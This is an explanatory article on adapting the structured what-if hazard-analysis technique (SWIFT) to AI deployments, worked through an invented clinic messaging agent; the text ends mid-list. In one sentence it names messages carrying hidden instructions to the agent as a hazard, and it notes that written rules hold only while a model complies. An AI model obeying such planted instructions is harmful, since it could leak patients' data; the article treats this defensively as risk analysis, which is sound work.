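# The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) for AI systems

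## What the structured what-if technique is and where it comes from

The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is a workshop method for finding out how a system could cause harm. A small team of people who know the system works through a list of headings, asks "what if?" questions under each one, and records the possible consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes needed. The method began in the chemical industry and later spread to shipping, defence and healthcare. It now appears in advice on AI systems, although very few people have published results from using it on one.

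A domestic deep fryer can illustrate the vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a couple of litres of very hot oil. A failure mode is a particular way the fryer or part of it can go wrong, such as the thermostat sticking so that the oil keeps heating. A safeguard is anything already in place that prevents or limits the harm, such as a cut-out that switches off the current above a certain temperature, or a fire blanket on the wall. Risk is the combination of how likely a fire is and how severe it would be. If the owner fits a better cut-out, the risk falls, although the oil is as hazardous as before.

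Some industries quantify that combination. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships* defines risk as frequency multiplied by severity, R = F × S, with severity measured in "equivalent fatalities". An accident that kills one person and happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships has a risk of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 per ship per year. A minor injury counts as 0.01 of a fatality, so one minor injury a year in a fleet of ten ships has the same risk, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

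*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the safety sense of "risk" with the looser one in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. The paper also uses "control" where SWIFT users tend to write "safeguard".

### One question and its answer

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a piece of online safety guidance, includes a sample study of a tanker pumping fuel into another ship. Two rows from its log sheet (the record of a session) look like this, slightly reworded:

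| Question category | What if? | Consequences | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating errors and other human factors | The operator connects the hose to the wrong tank on the receiving ship | The tank may overfill | Operator training and competence | Make sure the destination tank is correctly configured before pumping starts, with an independent check |
| External factors or influences | There is a heavy sea | The ships may collide | No transfer above wind force 4; a gap of 50 metres between the ships | (blank) |

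The wrong-tank row shows the whole method. Someone asks a question, and the team works out what the system would do. The pump moves 500 litres a minute and the receiving tank holds 20 cubic metres, so an empty tank would be full after 40 minutes. The tanker can carry 50 cubic metres, which is enough to overfill it. The team then lists what currently prevents an overfill and finds only that the operator knows the job. That is weak protection against a slip, so the team recommends an independent check. In the heavy-sea row, the existing safeguards seem adequate, so the team leaves the last cell empty, which is normal.

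A SWIFT study runs from preparation to recommendations and may need several sessions, each a single meeting. The leader prepares the study and facilitates the discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that most what-if reviews are qualitative and produce no figures of the R = F × S kind unless the team adds its own scoring.

### From chemical plants

SWIFT began as a way for the chemical process industry to identify hazards with less work than HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, which applies fixed guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system in turn. A SWIFT team looks at a whole system or subsystem at once. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, this saves time because the team doesn't have to go over the same deviations for each pipe and can move quickly through areas with well-understood hazards.

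The structure in the name comes from the question categories, the headings under which the team poses its questions. The original process-industry version had ten:

- material problems
- external effects or influences
- operating errors and other human factors
- analytical or sampling errors
- equipment or instrumentation malfunction
- process upsets of unspecified origin
- utility failures
- integrity failure or loss of containment
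- emergency operations
- environmental release

Most of these describe a plant with pipes and tanks. The exception is "process upsets of unspecified origin", which lets the team suppose that something has gone wrong without first saying why.

A plain what-if discussion has no such headings. People raise whatever comes to mind, so a group with three mechanical engineers may spend the afternoon on pumps and never get to the power supply. SWIFT's categories make the group change the subject. Plain checklists, on the other hand, are compiled largely from past accidents, standards and legislation, so a team that only works through one will tend to find problems that others have found before. SWIFT combines brainstorming with a checklist, in a fixed order. For each category, the team brainstorms until it runs out of ideas, and then the leader brings in a checklist of prepared prompts to catch what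 people have missed. The UK Ministry of Defence, which calls the method the Structured What-If Checklist Technique, warns against showing the checklist too early, because the team may treat it as a "cheat sheet" and stop thinking.

The same guidance lists among SWIFT's drawbacks that it relies entirely on what the participants know, and that outsiders have trouble checking a finished study for omissions because there is no formal structure to audit it against. Although the technique is called "structured", its headings only give a team places to look, without listing the hazards there. The ministry therefore considers SWIFT best suited to fairly simple failure scenarios, and says that people mostly use it to supplement more structured techniques.

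Descriptions of the method also differ on what provides the structure. Ziosi and colleagues describe a facilitator who combines "what if" with guidewords such as timing or amount, whereas the ministry describes categories and checklists. A guideword is a short prompt that suggests a departure from normal operation. For example, "timing" might lead someone to ask what happens if the fuel hose comes off early. A team can easily combine the two approaches by using guidewords within a category.

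### Shipping, defence and healthcare

SWIFT needed few changes when it moved from chemical plants to ships. The UK Ministry of Defence's marine list renames "analytical or sampling errors" as "measurement errors", gives maintenance its own heading, and drops the catch-all for unexplained upsets. It also extends loss of integrity to the hull as well as the tanks. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association describes SWIFT as a method that the marine field often uses for risk analysis, technically easier than the alternatives and usable while a design is still a concept. It notes two drawbacks. The results depend on the participants' experience, and a SWIFT worksheet does not explicitly set out the accident scenario, meaning the series of stages that leads from the initial condition to the harm. The ministry mentions only the first drawback.

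Hospitals already used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component or step can fail and with what effect. In *Beyond FMEA*, Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012) presented SWIFT to healthcare risk managers as a more efficient option. A hospital could use it alone, or use it first to survey a whole process and then apply FMEA, the slower method, where it was most needed. The paper includes a systematic review of SWIFT's use in healthcare, which concludes on limited evidence that staff appear to find the technique easy to learn, easy to use and credible. These qualities do not ensure that it identifies the hazards that matter.

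Card made the case more bluntly in a trade-press interview, *A new way to figure out what went wrong*. He said hospitals were spending a great deal of time on FMEA with no indication that the extra time led to better results, and that SWIFT could do well simply because it was so much faster. His argument relied on a lack of evidence for FMEA, but nobody had shown that SWIFT found as much either. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) later compared SWIFT with the healthcare version of FMEA in an anticoagulation clinic, in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*.

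*Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review covering 20 years of work in surgery, describes one study that used SWIFT and five that used a modified healthcare FMEA. Participants in the SWIFT study's group sessions identified 102 risks, and the top 20 recommendations covered about 75 per cent of the total estimated risk. That total presumably leaves out any hazard the participants didn't think of.

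SWIFT is also listed in IEC 31010:2019, the international catalogue of risk assessment techniques, which summarises many techniques and gives guidance on choosing among them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019) publishes it jointly with the standards body ISO, and the 2019 version is the second edition of a document from 2009. Inclusion means that the profession recognises a technique, but it doesn't show that the technique works on a particular kind of system, such as AI, which the process engineers did not have in mind.

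### Where it stands in AI work

The most detailed instructions for using SWIFT on AI in public services come from ETAPAS (Ethical Technology Adoption in Public Administration Services), a project on AI, robotics and big data that the European Commission funded and Italy's Ministry of Economy and Finance led. In its policy brief, ETAPAS names four cases on which it tested its assessment framework: a personnel platform for Italian public bodies, robots that assess patients' ability to walk, a chatbot named Kari that tells residents of Norwegian municipalities about local services, and a system for detecting fake news. The framework covers 34 risks in eight categories, with an accompanying set of indicators, according to *Empowering the public sector with disruptive technologies*, a results page from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

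Interoperable Europe's *Validation process of the RDT Indicator Framework* (RDT stands for "responsible disruptive technology") places the SWIFT workshop in the last of three phases. An agency first describes its context, then assesses the risks with other tools, and finally holds the workshop as part of validation and fine-tuning. Interoperable Europe's *Final validation workshop preparation* calls for 15 to 20 stakeholders, two to four hours and a what-if matrix. It lists twelve steps, from preparing guidewords to commissioning a deeper analysis if the workshop falls short. One step is to identify risks through what-if questions, but the workshop is mainly meant to check whether the indicators and mitigation measures already chosen are complete, correct and specific.

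These are instructions, not a record of a workshop. ETAPAS does report lessons from its four cases, such as that teams with less mature technology found it easier to imagine future risks, and that it helped to have users of the technology in the room. But the lessons come from the ETAPAS methodology as a whole, so they can't count as findings about SWIFT.

Smith, who leads on digital health clinical safety for the Irish health service, recommends that health organisations use SWIFT to compile their hazard logs. Her advice is in *Digital Health Clinical Safety*, a set of slides on the eHealth Ireland website. A hazard log is a lasting record of a system's hazards and of what the organisation is doing about each, and the log sheet from a SWIFT session can feed into it. Smith wants the group to include clinical, administrative and technical staff and a patient partner. In one of her sample entries,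 a bad blood-pressure cuff leads to nobody noticing that a patient is deteriorating. The slides mention AI algorithms only once, in a list with apps, wearables, digital systems and clinical decision support, and none of the advice is specific to them. Her version of SWIFT is also a light one, in which everybody lists what they think could go wrong. Without categories or a checklist, this is close to the plain what-if discussion that SWIFT was meant to improve on.

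Work on autonomous ships comes closer to an engineering application. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's manual covers ships on which sailors make the final decisions with support from shore or from an AI system's proposals. It lists SWIFT, FMEA and HAZOP as common methods of analysis. Several of its sample hazards would apply to many AI deployments, such as a crew's overconfidence in the automation or an alarm whose reason nobody can understand. However, its sample SWIFT worksheet covers an ordinary collision hazard for a gas carrier in harbour. A later version, *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), also covers ships on which the final decision-maker is not a sailor and adds three long practical examples. The manual leaves the choice of method open, so these examples do not necessarily use SWIFT.

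Researchers who study the most capable AI systems have mostly not adopted SWIFT. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, started from the IEC catalogue and looked for techniques that could help companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic assess catastrophic risks. They noted that SWIFT takes relatively little time, but left it out because it resembles the fishbone method, in which a team draws a diagram backwards from a risk to its possible sources. They favoured the fishbone because it gives more freedom, having no predetermined guidewords, and also provides a picture. The objection about freedom is weaker for the version of SWIFT with categories, where people may ask anything they like under a heading. A what-if question can also start from a small departure whose outcome nobody has yet worked out, whereas a fishbone needs a known risk. The paper's survey of earlier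 work lists applications of FMEA, HAZOP and preliminary hazard analysis to AI, but none of SWIFT.

Similar techniques are also neglected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes structured methods for analysing risks in advance, such as those used in nuclear safety and flight control, as "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". Ziosi and colleagues add that methods built for bounded, deterministic systems can be hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A fuel pump, for example, has one function and only a few ways to fail. The objection is weaker for a model that an organisation uses for one narrow task, with known users and a few tools, than for the same model considered in general.

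The public record on SWIFT and AI consists mainly of instructions, recommendations and entries in lists of techniques. It contains almost no completed studies of an AI deployment with a log sheet that others could inspect and a count of what the team found and missed. Anyone who runs a study today has to draw on experience from ships, hospitals and chemical plants and judge how well it applies to AI.

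From here on, the example is an invented clinic with made-up figures. Its AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, reads 400 patient messages a day. It sends routine replies, books appointments and flags the roughly 8 urgent messages to a nurse. The clinic's AI deployment consists of the model, its data, tools and permissions, the patients and staff who use it, and the work around it, including what the nurse does with flagged messages.

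## Drawing the boundary and choosing the team

Before anyone asks a what-if question, the leader of a SWIFT study has to decide what the study is for, what it covers and who will take part. These decisions depend on each other. A clinic that leaves its telephone line out of the study won't think to invite the receptionist who answers it, and without the receptionist nobody is likely to point out that the line matters. To avoid this problem, the leader can draft the scope alone and let the team correct it at the start of the first session, which is where the UK Ministry of Defence places the discussion of scope.

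### Purpose

A useful statement of purpose specifies the decision that the review will inform. If the purpose is only to "review the safety of our AI", the team can't tell when it has finished. The invented clinic could ask whether its agent may keep sending routine replies that no staff member has read, and what would have to change first.

Many studies concern a change to an existing way of working. For these, the ministry wants the team to discuss the technical reason for the change, its expected effect on safety and health, any new procedures or training, and how long the change will last. The team should also agree on which kinds of problems to consider, such as injury, damage to the environment or poor quality. In an AI deployment, a team that considers only injury may overlook a leak of private messages, or worse service for patients who write in broken English.

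### Boundary

The boundary should enclose the whole AI system, even though the model is the new part. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that the EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, and found surprisingly little empirical work on analysing hazards at the system level. Ziosi and colleagues see a similar gap in the risk management of the most capable models, where developers pay less systematic attention to the deployment context. This can hide how configuration and integration affect the actual risk.

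Suppose a patient writes to the clinic about chest pain at ten to five on a Friday. The agent flags the message within a minute, but the nurse goes home at five without opening it, and no one sees the flag until Monday. If the boundary includes only the agent, the team would find no failure, because the agent flagged the message correctly. A boundary that runs from the patient pressing "send" to the patient getting care would also include the nurse's working hours and the automatic acknowledgement, which could have given an emergency number.

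The wider boundary also includes management. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats organisational and social practices around AI as hazards in their own right. If the clinic's manager cancels the weekly check of replies because it has found no problems for months, the risk rises even though the model hasn't changed. The paper also recommends removing points of hazard from a design where possible, so that there is less to control. For example, the clinic could give the agent no means of cancelling appointments.

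Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, offers a way to test whether a boundary is wide enough. He sorts the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. He first developed this scheme from the fatal Uber self-driving car collision of 2018, then applied it to healthcare in 40 interviews. One organisational source is "invisible automation", where people lack the means to notice what a highly automated system is doing. One epistemic source is "learning lag", where operations move faster than the organisation can learn from surprises. A boundary around the model would cover little beyond the technological sources. The interviews ended in August 2021 and often referred to software for reading medical images, so a team looking at an agent that writes to patients has to adapt the scheme.

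The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project concerned highly automated infusion technology, but it set its scope around the task of managing intravenous medication in an intensive care unit, where staff make many errors in preparing and giving drugs. This scope is wider than the pump, which can run at exactly the right rate and still deliver a drug that someone mixed at the wrong strength.

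No team can study an entire health service, so a workable rule is to include everything the organisation can change, plus its handovers with everything it can't. For example, the clinic can't change how the ambulance service works, but it controls what the agent tells patients about when to call an ambulance. Potts and colleagues used a task diagram that stopped at the edge of one service, and so missed the serious risks between organisations. They recommend "fuzzy boundaries", which means the team records an issue that seems out of scope and regularly reviews whether the scope should change.

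### Describing the deployment

The team needs a written description that everybody accepts as accurate. For an AI deployment it should cover at least the nine items below.

| Item | The invented clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A language model on the supplier's servers; the supplier gives 14 days' notice of a new version |
| Instructions given to it | Two pages, including a list of symptoms to flag and a ban on advice about doses |
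| Data it sees | The patient's message and the past year's appointments, but no medical records |
| Tools and permissions | It can send replies, create appointments and flag messages; it cannot cancel appointments |
| Users | One nurse and two receptionists |
| People affected | Patients who write, relatives who write for them, and patients who only telephone but need the same appointments |
| Monitoring | A receptionist reads 20 replies every Friday |
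| Manual fallback | The receptionists answer the messages themselves |
| Organisations on either side | The agent's supplier, the appointment software company, the local hospital and the ambulance service |

Precise entries let the team test a safeguard before relying on it, whereas a vague entry such as "We monitor the replies" can make a weak safeguard sound reassuring. Over five days the agent handles 2,000 messages, flags those it identifies as urgent and replies to the rest. About 40 of the messages are urgent. Suppose the agent mistakes one urgent message a week for a routine one and replies to it. On Friday the receptionist checks 20 of the week's roughly 1,960 replies. If the receptionist picks them at random, the chance of finding the mistake is about 1 per cent.

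The fallback has a similar weakness. If answering a message by hand takes three minutes, a day's 400 messages take 20 hours. Two receptionists could not answer them all in a day, even if they did nothing else.

For each limit on the agent, the description should state what enforces it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), rules in ordinary language are easy to write but rely on the model to follow them, whereas an access-control system can enforce a limit from outside the model. The clinic's ban on dose advice is of the first kind, a written instruction that holds only as long as the model complies. Its ban on cancelling appointments is of the second kind, because the appointment software rejects the request whatever the model writes. Listing both simply as "safeguards" on a log sheet would hide this difference. The clinic should also record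 two other items from the paper's classification scheme: the default where nobody has set a rule, and whether the limits change during a session.

The team can learn little from a product's name about what the product will do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that the same agent framework can serve different tasks with different software tools. It also distinguishes an agent, which observes its surroundings and decides what to do, from a workflow, in which a language model carries out steps in a predetermined order. A flow chart can describe a workflow fairly completely, but for an agent the team also needs a list of the actions it can take and some records of what it has done.

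General lists of AI hazards help in checking a description of the system, but their ratings may not fit a particular system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) rates external dependencies, such as unverified outside software, as easy to identify and high in severity. It rates over-reliance by users as hard to identify and low in severity. At the clinic, over-reliance could be more serious, because a nurse who trusts the agent to find every urgent message will stop looking through the others, and nobody else checks them. The entry for "users" should therefore record what staff actually do, including any shortcuts they take.

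### A workflow map from prostate cancer diagnosis

The best published model for this kind of preparation comes from hospital pathology. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines the Paige Prostate Suite, software that looks for cancer in digital images of biopsy slides and grades what it finds. Regulators had already approved it for use in the UK. The researchers worked with one of three NHS trusts that were trying it out, to learn what could still go wrong once a hospital started using it with its own computers and routines.

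They used SHARD rather than SWIFT. SHARD is a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems that applies the guidewords "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information. Their preparation would suit a SWIFT team equally well, because it starts with the work that surrounds the AI.

The study used two maps. The clinical map follows a biopsy from the patient through the laboratory and the scanner to the pathologist, who can click an "AI button" to see the software's output before making the final diagnosis. This map was the same for all three trusts. The technical map shows what each computer sends to the others, and it differed between trusts. One connected the software directly to its laboratory information system, another used its specimen-tracking system, and the third exported images every day and uploaded them to the cloud.

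The technical map for the hospital in the study included a step unrelated to how well the software recognises cancer. The hospital did not want the software to have patients' identities, so it removed them before sending the images and then had to match the results to the patients. A mismatch could put one patient's clear result beside another patient's name. As a safeguard, the hospital's IT specialists created a unique link for each patient that opens the right results. The authors judged that the overall risk of a false negative or a false positive was the same as during development, because the links offset the risk the hospital had introduced by removing identities.

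The analysis identified eight hazards. The software might miss cancer on a slide, report cancer where there is none, or deliver its output late. In the other five, it correctly detects cancer but gets a detail wrong, such as the location or the grade. When the list was later compared with the developer's own hazard log, four of these five turned out to be more exact versions of a single entry about false measurement or grading.

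The comparison by Jia and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that they identified new hazards that development could not have revealed. Three of the four refined hazards concern the tissue map, which shows suspicious areas as an overlay and came with the UK and European version of the product. The fourth arises from using the detection and grading tools together. The clearest addition from the hospital itself is the possible mismatch after removing identities, which Jia and colleagues list as a cause of false results and not as a separate hazard.

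The workflow also determined how serious each hazard was. The paper rated late output as negligible because pathologists can report without the software. That rating would not fit the invented clinic, because its receptionists can't get through a day's messages by hand.

The paper uses a bow-tie diagram to show how safeguards relate to causes and consequences. The unwanted event sits in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. In the paper's example, the software correctly reports a slide as cancerous but highlights a harmless spot. In an earlier study, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after seeing such a highlight. That was before the developer added the tissue map, which now appears in the diagram as a safeguard on the right. If every safeguard is on the right, the team has only prepared for the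 event and should look for ways to prevent it. A SWIFT log sheet puts both kinds of safeguard in one column, so a bow-tie diagram is worth drawing for the worst few entries.

The last product was a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Its top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the software in the hospital. That claim rests on claims about particular hazards, which rest on claims about particular safeguards, each of which needs evidence. The authors published an outline of the argument, which a hospital would still need to complete. They marked the lowest claims "to be developed" because the evidence had to come from the wider evaluation and from local safety teams.

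They also describe three patients' cases in which four of the eight hazards occurred, though the software's error did not decide the final diagnosis. These cases are good evidence that the hazards are real, but they can't show what the team missed. The authors had too little operational data to calculate how often each hazard occurs, and did not study whether pathologists come to trust the software too much.

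### Dividing the system into sections

The leader next divides the system into sections, which can be large. The UK Ministry of Defence's examples of a single section are a ship's propulsion system and all the procedures from leaving a berth to leaving the harbour. Large sections make it easier to see how parts affect each other, but also easier to miss something. The ministry advises erring on the side of too much detail.

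It recommends smaller sections where the materials are unusually hazardous, the conditions are extreme, the system or its controls are very complex, the equipment is unusual, or the consequences could be severe. These conditions have fairly natural counterparts in an AI deployment:

- very sensitive data, or permission to do things that nobody can undo
- use far outside the normal load or the normal kind of input
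- an agent that chooses its own steps, or several agents that act on each other's output
- a model or tool that the organisation has never used before
- possible death or serious injury, or harm to many people at once

It makes sense to use small sections only where severe harm is possible. A language-model agent will nearly always meet one of the conditions above, so a leader who applied them mechanically would divide the whole system into small sections and lose the speed that makes SWIFT attractive. The invented clinic might have sections for routine replies, appointments, urgent messages, and updates and outages. Only the urgent-messages section needs dividing further, into the agent recognising the message, the flag reaching the nurse, and the nurse acting on it.

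Dividing the system into sections, however, can hide failures that cross from one section to another. For example, a patient may ask for an appointment and mention chest pain in the last line. If the agent treats the message as a booking, the failure begins in the section on appointments but causes harm in the section on urgent messages. The leader should therefore follow a few whole messages from start to finish as well as taking the sections in turn. Where a small section is still too intricate for what-if questions, the ministry suggests using HAZOP.

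### The team

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight people, including the leader and a recorder, who keeps the log sheet. For a ship, at least one member should have technical expertise and one or two should have operated that kind of ship. Specialists in maintenance, safety or other areas join when the subject requires them.

Unlike a HAZOP leader, a SWIFT leader may take part in the discussion, and expert knowledge of the system can be an advantage. The ministry wants leaders to be trained in running such studies and to avoid steering the outcome. In a narrow study, the leader can also keep the record. If the study is likely to last more than half a day, a separate recorder is better, because a leader who is short of time will write incomplete notes.

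An AI deployment needs four kinds of knowledge that may not come with the usual job titles.

**Frontline staff** know how the work is really done. At the clinic this means the nurse who receives the flags and a receptionist, not only their manager.

The team should include **someone who knows the model's behaviour** from watching it handle the organisation's own cases, including the ones it got wrong. An IT worker who has tested the agent on several hundred of the clinic's messages would be more useful than a general machine learning expert who has never read any.

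**Someone from the supplier** can explain what the supplier has tested and what it plans to change, but also has an interest in the product looking safe. Two of the prostate study's seven authors had worked for Paige, as the paper declares, and the study would have been hard to do without the company's expertise. A sensible precaution is to ask the supplier for facts and let the people who depend on a safeguard judge whether it is good enough.

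**Someone who speaks for those affected** knows things about the input that staff may not, for instance that worried patients often play down a symptom. Professionals easily outnumber such people. Macrae interviewed 35 people, 17 of them in regulatory or national governance roles and only one representing patients.

In the prostate study, people with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds analysed the clinical map, and the IT manager of a hospital's cellular pathology department helped with the technical one. A SWIFT leader could sensibly do the same and invite some specialists only for the section they know. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends something similar for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions in a model of who or what controls what. The analysts build that model by questioning various people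 with in-depth knowledge of the system's design and deployment.

By contrast, the SWIFT group in the anticoagulation study by Potts and colleagues consisted of three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, all from the lead hospital or the university that supplied the software. That team was reasonable for examining the service's internal work, but it included nobody from the general practices and other services that shared its patients.

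A team of eight is enough for the invented clinic: a leader, a recorder, the nurse, a receptionist, a doctor, the IT worker who tested the agent, an engineer from the supplier and a patient representative. The engineer will probably come from the firm that built the agent, since a small clinic is unlikely to get anyone from the company that trained the underlying model. When an expert can't attend, the ministry suggests collecting that person's questions beforehand and adding them to the checklist.

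### Documents

According to the ministry, a SWIFT study needs the same reference documents as a HAZOP, and it goes better the more complete and current they are. For a ship or a chemical plant, these are mostly drawings and procedures. For an AI deployment, the leader should collect the full text of the instructions, the list of permissions, the workflow map, any reports of past incidents, and the supplier's system card, which describes the system and how it behaves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* also recommends design documents and reproducible traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did) to remedy poor transparency.

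Real cases are also worth including. The clinic could bring the 40 or so urgent messages from one week, with the names removed, and a sample of the messages the agent treated as routine. A collection of only flagged messages would leave out any urgent ones the agent missed.

All the preparation material should carry a date and a version number. If the supplier replaces the model after the preparation, the description and the traces no longer match the clinic's system, and the leader has to check them again before the team meets.

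The ministry's guidance is inconsistent about whether the team should see the checklist of prompts. In one place the leader circulates it to the whole team for review before the first session, and in another the leader withholds it from the people who will brainstorm. A reasonable compromise is to send everyone the system description and supporting documents a week ahead, and to ask one or two people outside the team to review the checklist.

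## Writing the questions for an AI system

Once the team has described the deployment, it needs headings for its questions. No published work seems to have adapted SWIFT's ten original categories to AI, so the version below is new, and a leader should feel free to change it. The sample questions are all about the invented clinic.

| Original category | For an AI deployment | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
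| Material problems | Data problems | What if a woman writes from her own account about her father's chest pain, and the agent looks at her appointments instead of his? |
| External effects or influences | Outside events and interference | What if a measles case at a local school triples the number of messages overnight? |
| Operating errors and other human factors | Mistakes by staff and patients, including too much trust in the agent | What if the nurse opens a flagged message while she is on the telephone, so that it no longer shows as new, and then forgets it? |
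| Analytical or sampling errors | Evaluation and monitoring errors | What if the receptionist takes Friday's 20 replies from the top of the list, so that nobody ever checks the ones sent at night? |
| Equipment or instrumentation malfunction | Faults in the model, its tools or connected software | What if the appointment software saves a booking but reports an error, and the agent books again? |
| Process upsets of unspecified origin | Unexplained changes in behaviour | What if the agent flags three messages a day for a week instead of the usual eight, and nobody knows why? |
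| Utility failures | Supplier outages | What if the supplier's servers go down at nine on a Monday morning and come back at two? |
| Integrity failure or loss of containment | Leaked data or actions beyond permission | What if a man writes in his ex-wife's name to ask when she last came to the clinic, and the agent tells him? |
| Emergency operations | Shut-off and manual fallback | What if the manager switches the agent off at noon and nobody can tell which of the morning's messages it has answered? |
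| Environmental release | Harm to people who don't use the system | What if the agent gives all the early appointments to people who write at night, and patients who telephone at eight find none left? |

Some of these translations are nearly literal. A chemist who draws a sample from the wrong part of a tank gets a misleading result, and so does a receptionist who reads only the replies at the top of a list. Data resembles a plant's raw material, because bad input can cause problems even when all the equipment works. "Environmental release" is the least direct translation. In a plant it means that something harmful reaches the surroundings, so the AI version covers people who are affected by the system but never chose to use it.

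The marine version of SWIFT dropped the category for upsets of unspecified origin, but an AI team should keep it. If the agent goes from raising eight flags a day to three, the cause could be a new model version, a change in the connected software or a quiet week, and even the supplier may not know which. The team can still work out who would notice the drop and how long it would take them.

Many questions fit under more than one heading. For example, a message that contains hidden instructions to the agent is bad data, outside interference, and a possible cause of a leak. The team can put the question under any of these headings, as long as somebody asks it.

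In the process industry, teams take the categories in their original order. For other industries, the UK Ministry of Defence wants the team to rank the categories by the system's hazards first and start at the top. The clinic's worst outcome is an urgent message that nobody acts on, so its team could reasonably begin with human error and monitoring, and leave supplier outages for later because everyone notices them.

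### From a vague question to a useful one

The ministry accepts questions that begin with "What if", "How could" or "Is it possible", as long as they make the group think through what might happen and how it would end.

A what-if question should be specific enough that everyone at the table pictures the same event. "What if the AI makes a mistake?" is too broad. "What if the agent treats an urgent message as routine?" is better, but it covers both a patient who gives up waiting and phones within the hour and a patient who waits all weekend. A more specific version is "What if a patient writes on Friday evening that he has a bit of tightness in his chest, and the agent replies with advice on booking a check-up?" The IT worker can then say how the agent has handled similar wording, and the patient representative can say whether people would take such a reply as reassurance.

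One way to test a question is to ask whether two people who know the system would give roughly the same account of what happens next. If they wouldn't, the question probably combines two or three questions.

A question can also be too narrow. "What if the nurse misses a flag because her phone battery is flat?" will lead the team to recommend a spare charger, which won't help when the nurse is ill. A better question usually names the event and leaves the cause open, unless different causes would lead to different harm.

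Guidewords help when the team has one good question and needs more like it. If the agent is supposed to flag urgent messages to the nurse, "late" suggests a flag that arrives after she has gone home. "More" suggests an agent that flags 80 messages a day, leaving her to find the 8 urgent ones. Unlike a HAZOP team, a SWIFT team can skip the guidewords that don't lead to a sensible question.

Koessler and Schuett also give timing and amount as examples of SWIFT guidewords. These suit a fuel pump better than a language model, which can send one reply at the right moment and still get the content wrong. The guidewords from the prostate cancer study would be a useful addition because they include "incorrect" and "commission" (doing something the system shouldn't do at all).

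### Guidewords for ethical hazards

Ordinary guidewords describe departures from what the designer intended, so they can miss harm from a system that works as intended, such as one that deceives people about whether they are talking to a human. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) therefore proposes X-HAZOP, a family of methods based on HAZOP that put more weight on the discussion that follows each guideword. EHAZOP, its version for ethical hazards, compares the system with what its users expect, because a person who believes a system is biased may suffer from that belief whether or not the bias exists.

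The method has eight guidewords. The table merges "reverse" with "opposite" because Menon and Rainer define "reverse" as the opposite of "the writer's assumed intent". That phrase seems to come from their related method for criticising fiction. The clinic questions are invented.

| Guideword | Compared with what the user expects, the function or characteristic | Question about the clinic agent |
|---|---|---|
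| Early | comes sooner | What if a reply arrives within seconds, and the patient concludes that nobody took her message seriously? |
| Late | comes later | What if a patient learns that he is writing to software only after he has described something intimate? |
| Never | doesn't come at all | What if a patient assumes that a nurse will read her message in the end, and no one does? |
| As well as | comes in addition to something else | What if the agent answers a question about opening hours and also mentions the patient's missed appointments? |
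| More | is greater | What if the agent is so friendly that a lonely patient starts writing to it every day? |
| Less | is smaller | What if people who write in broken English get shorter and less helpful replies? |
| Opposite or reverse | is the contrary | What if a patient writes because he can't bear to talk about his drinking, and the reply tells him to telephone? |

Users of EHAZOP can combine a guideword with one of the system's functions or characteristics, such as its appearance or degree of autonomy. For example, combining "less" with "autonomy" leads to the question of what would happen if a robot acted less independently than its user expected.

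Menon and Rainer tried the method with five people whose backgrounds included safety, ethical analysis, architecture and narrative analysis. The group examined Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen that can move around and look at people. The word "more" led the group to hazards such as loss of privacy, dehumanisation and addiction to the robot, while "opposite" led to deception and loss of trust, among others. Two of the group's hazards do not appear in the usual lists, such as the British standard on ethical hazards of robots. These were the erosion of the user's confidence and a change in what an activity means to the user because of how the robot responds to it.

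That result is modest but useful, since the participants ran out of time before trying all the combinations. They believed they would have missed some of the hazards without the method, but no other group examined the same robot without guidewords, so their belief is the only evidence for this. They considered the discussion after the guidewords the most useful part, and Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator should become a note-taker at that stage. A SWIFT leader could use the guidewords for half an hour at the end of the human factors category without adopting the whole method.

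### Building the checklist

The checklist has to come after the brainstorm because reading a list influences what people think of next. After ten prompts about hackers, the next idea is likely to be another kind of hacking. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes this effect in hazard analyses drafted by an AI system. Reviewers easily find more hazards of the kinds already listed, but have trouble thinking of any that would require them to divide up the system differently. A list written by a person probably has the same effect.

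Brainstorming first also lets the leader check how well the team knows the area. If the team has already raised 15 of the 20 prompts for a category by the time the leader reads them out, it knows the area well. If it has raised only 3, it may lack somebody with the right knowledge. This comparison is useful only if the team hasn't seen the list beforehand.

For ships, the UK Ministry of Defence offers a sample checklist to start from, and notes that the classification scheme of an accident database can be a good source of further prompts. AI has similar public sources, and Ziosi and colleagues discuss four that would suit a SWIFT leader:

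- The AI Risk Repository is a collection of AI risks.
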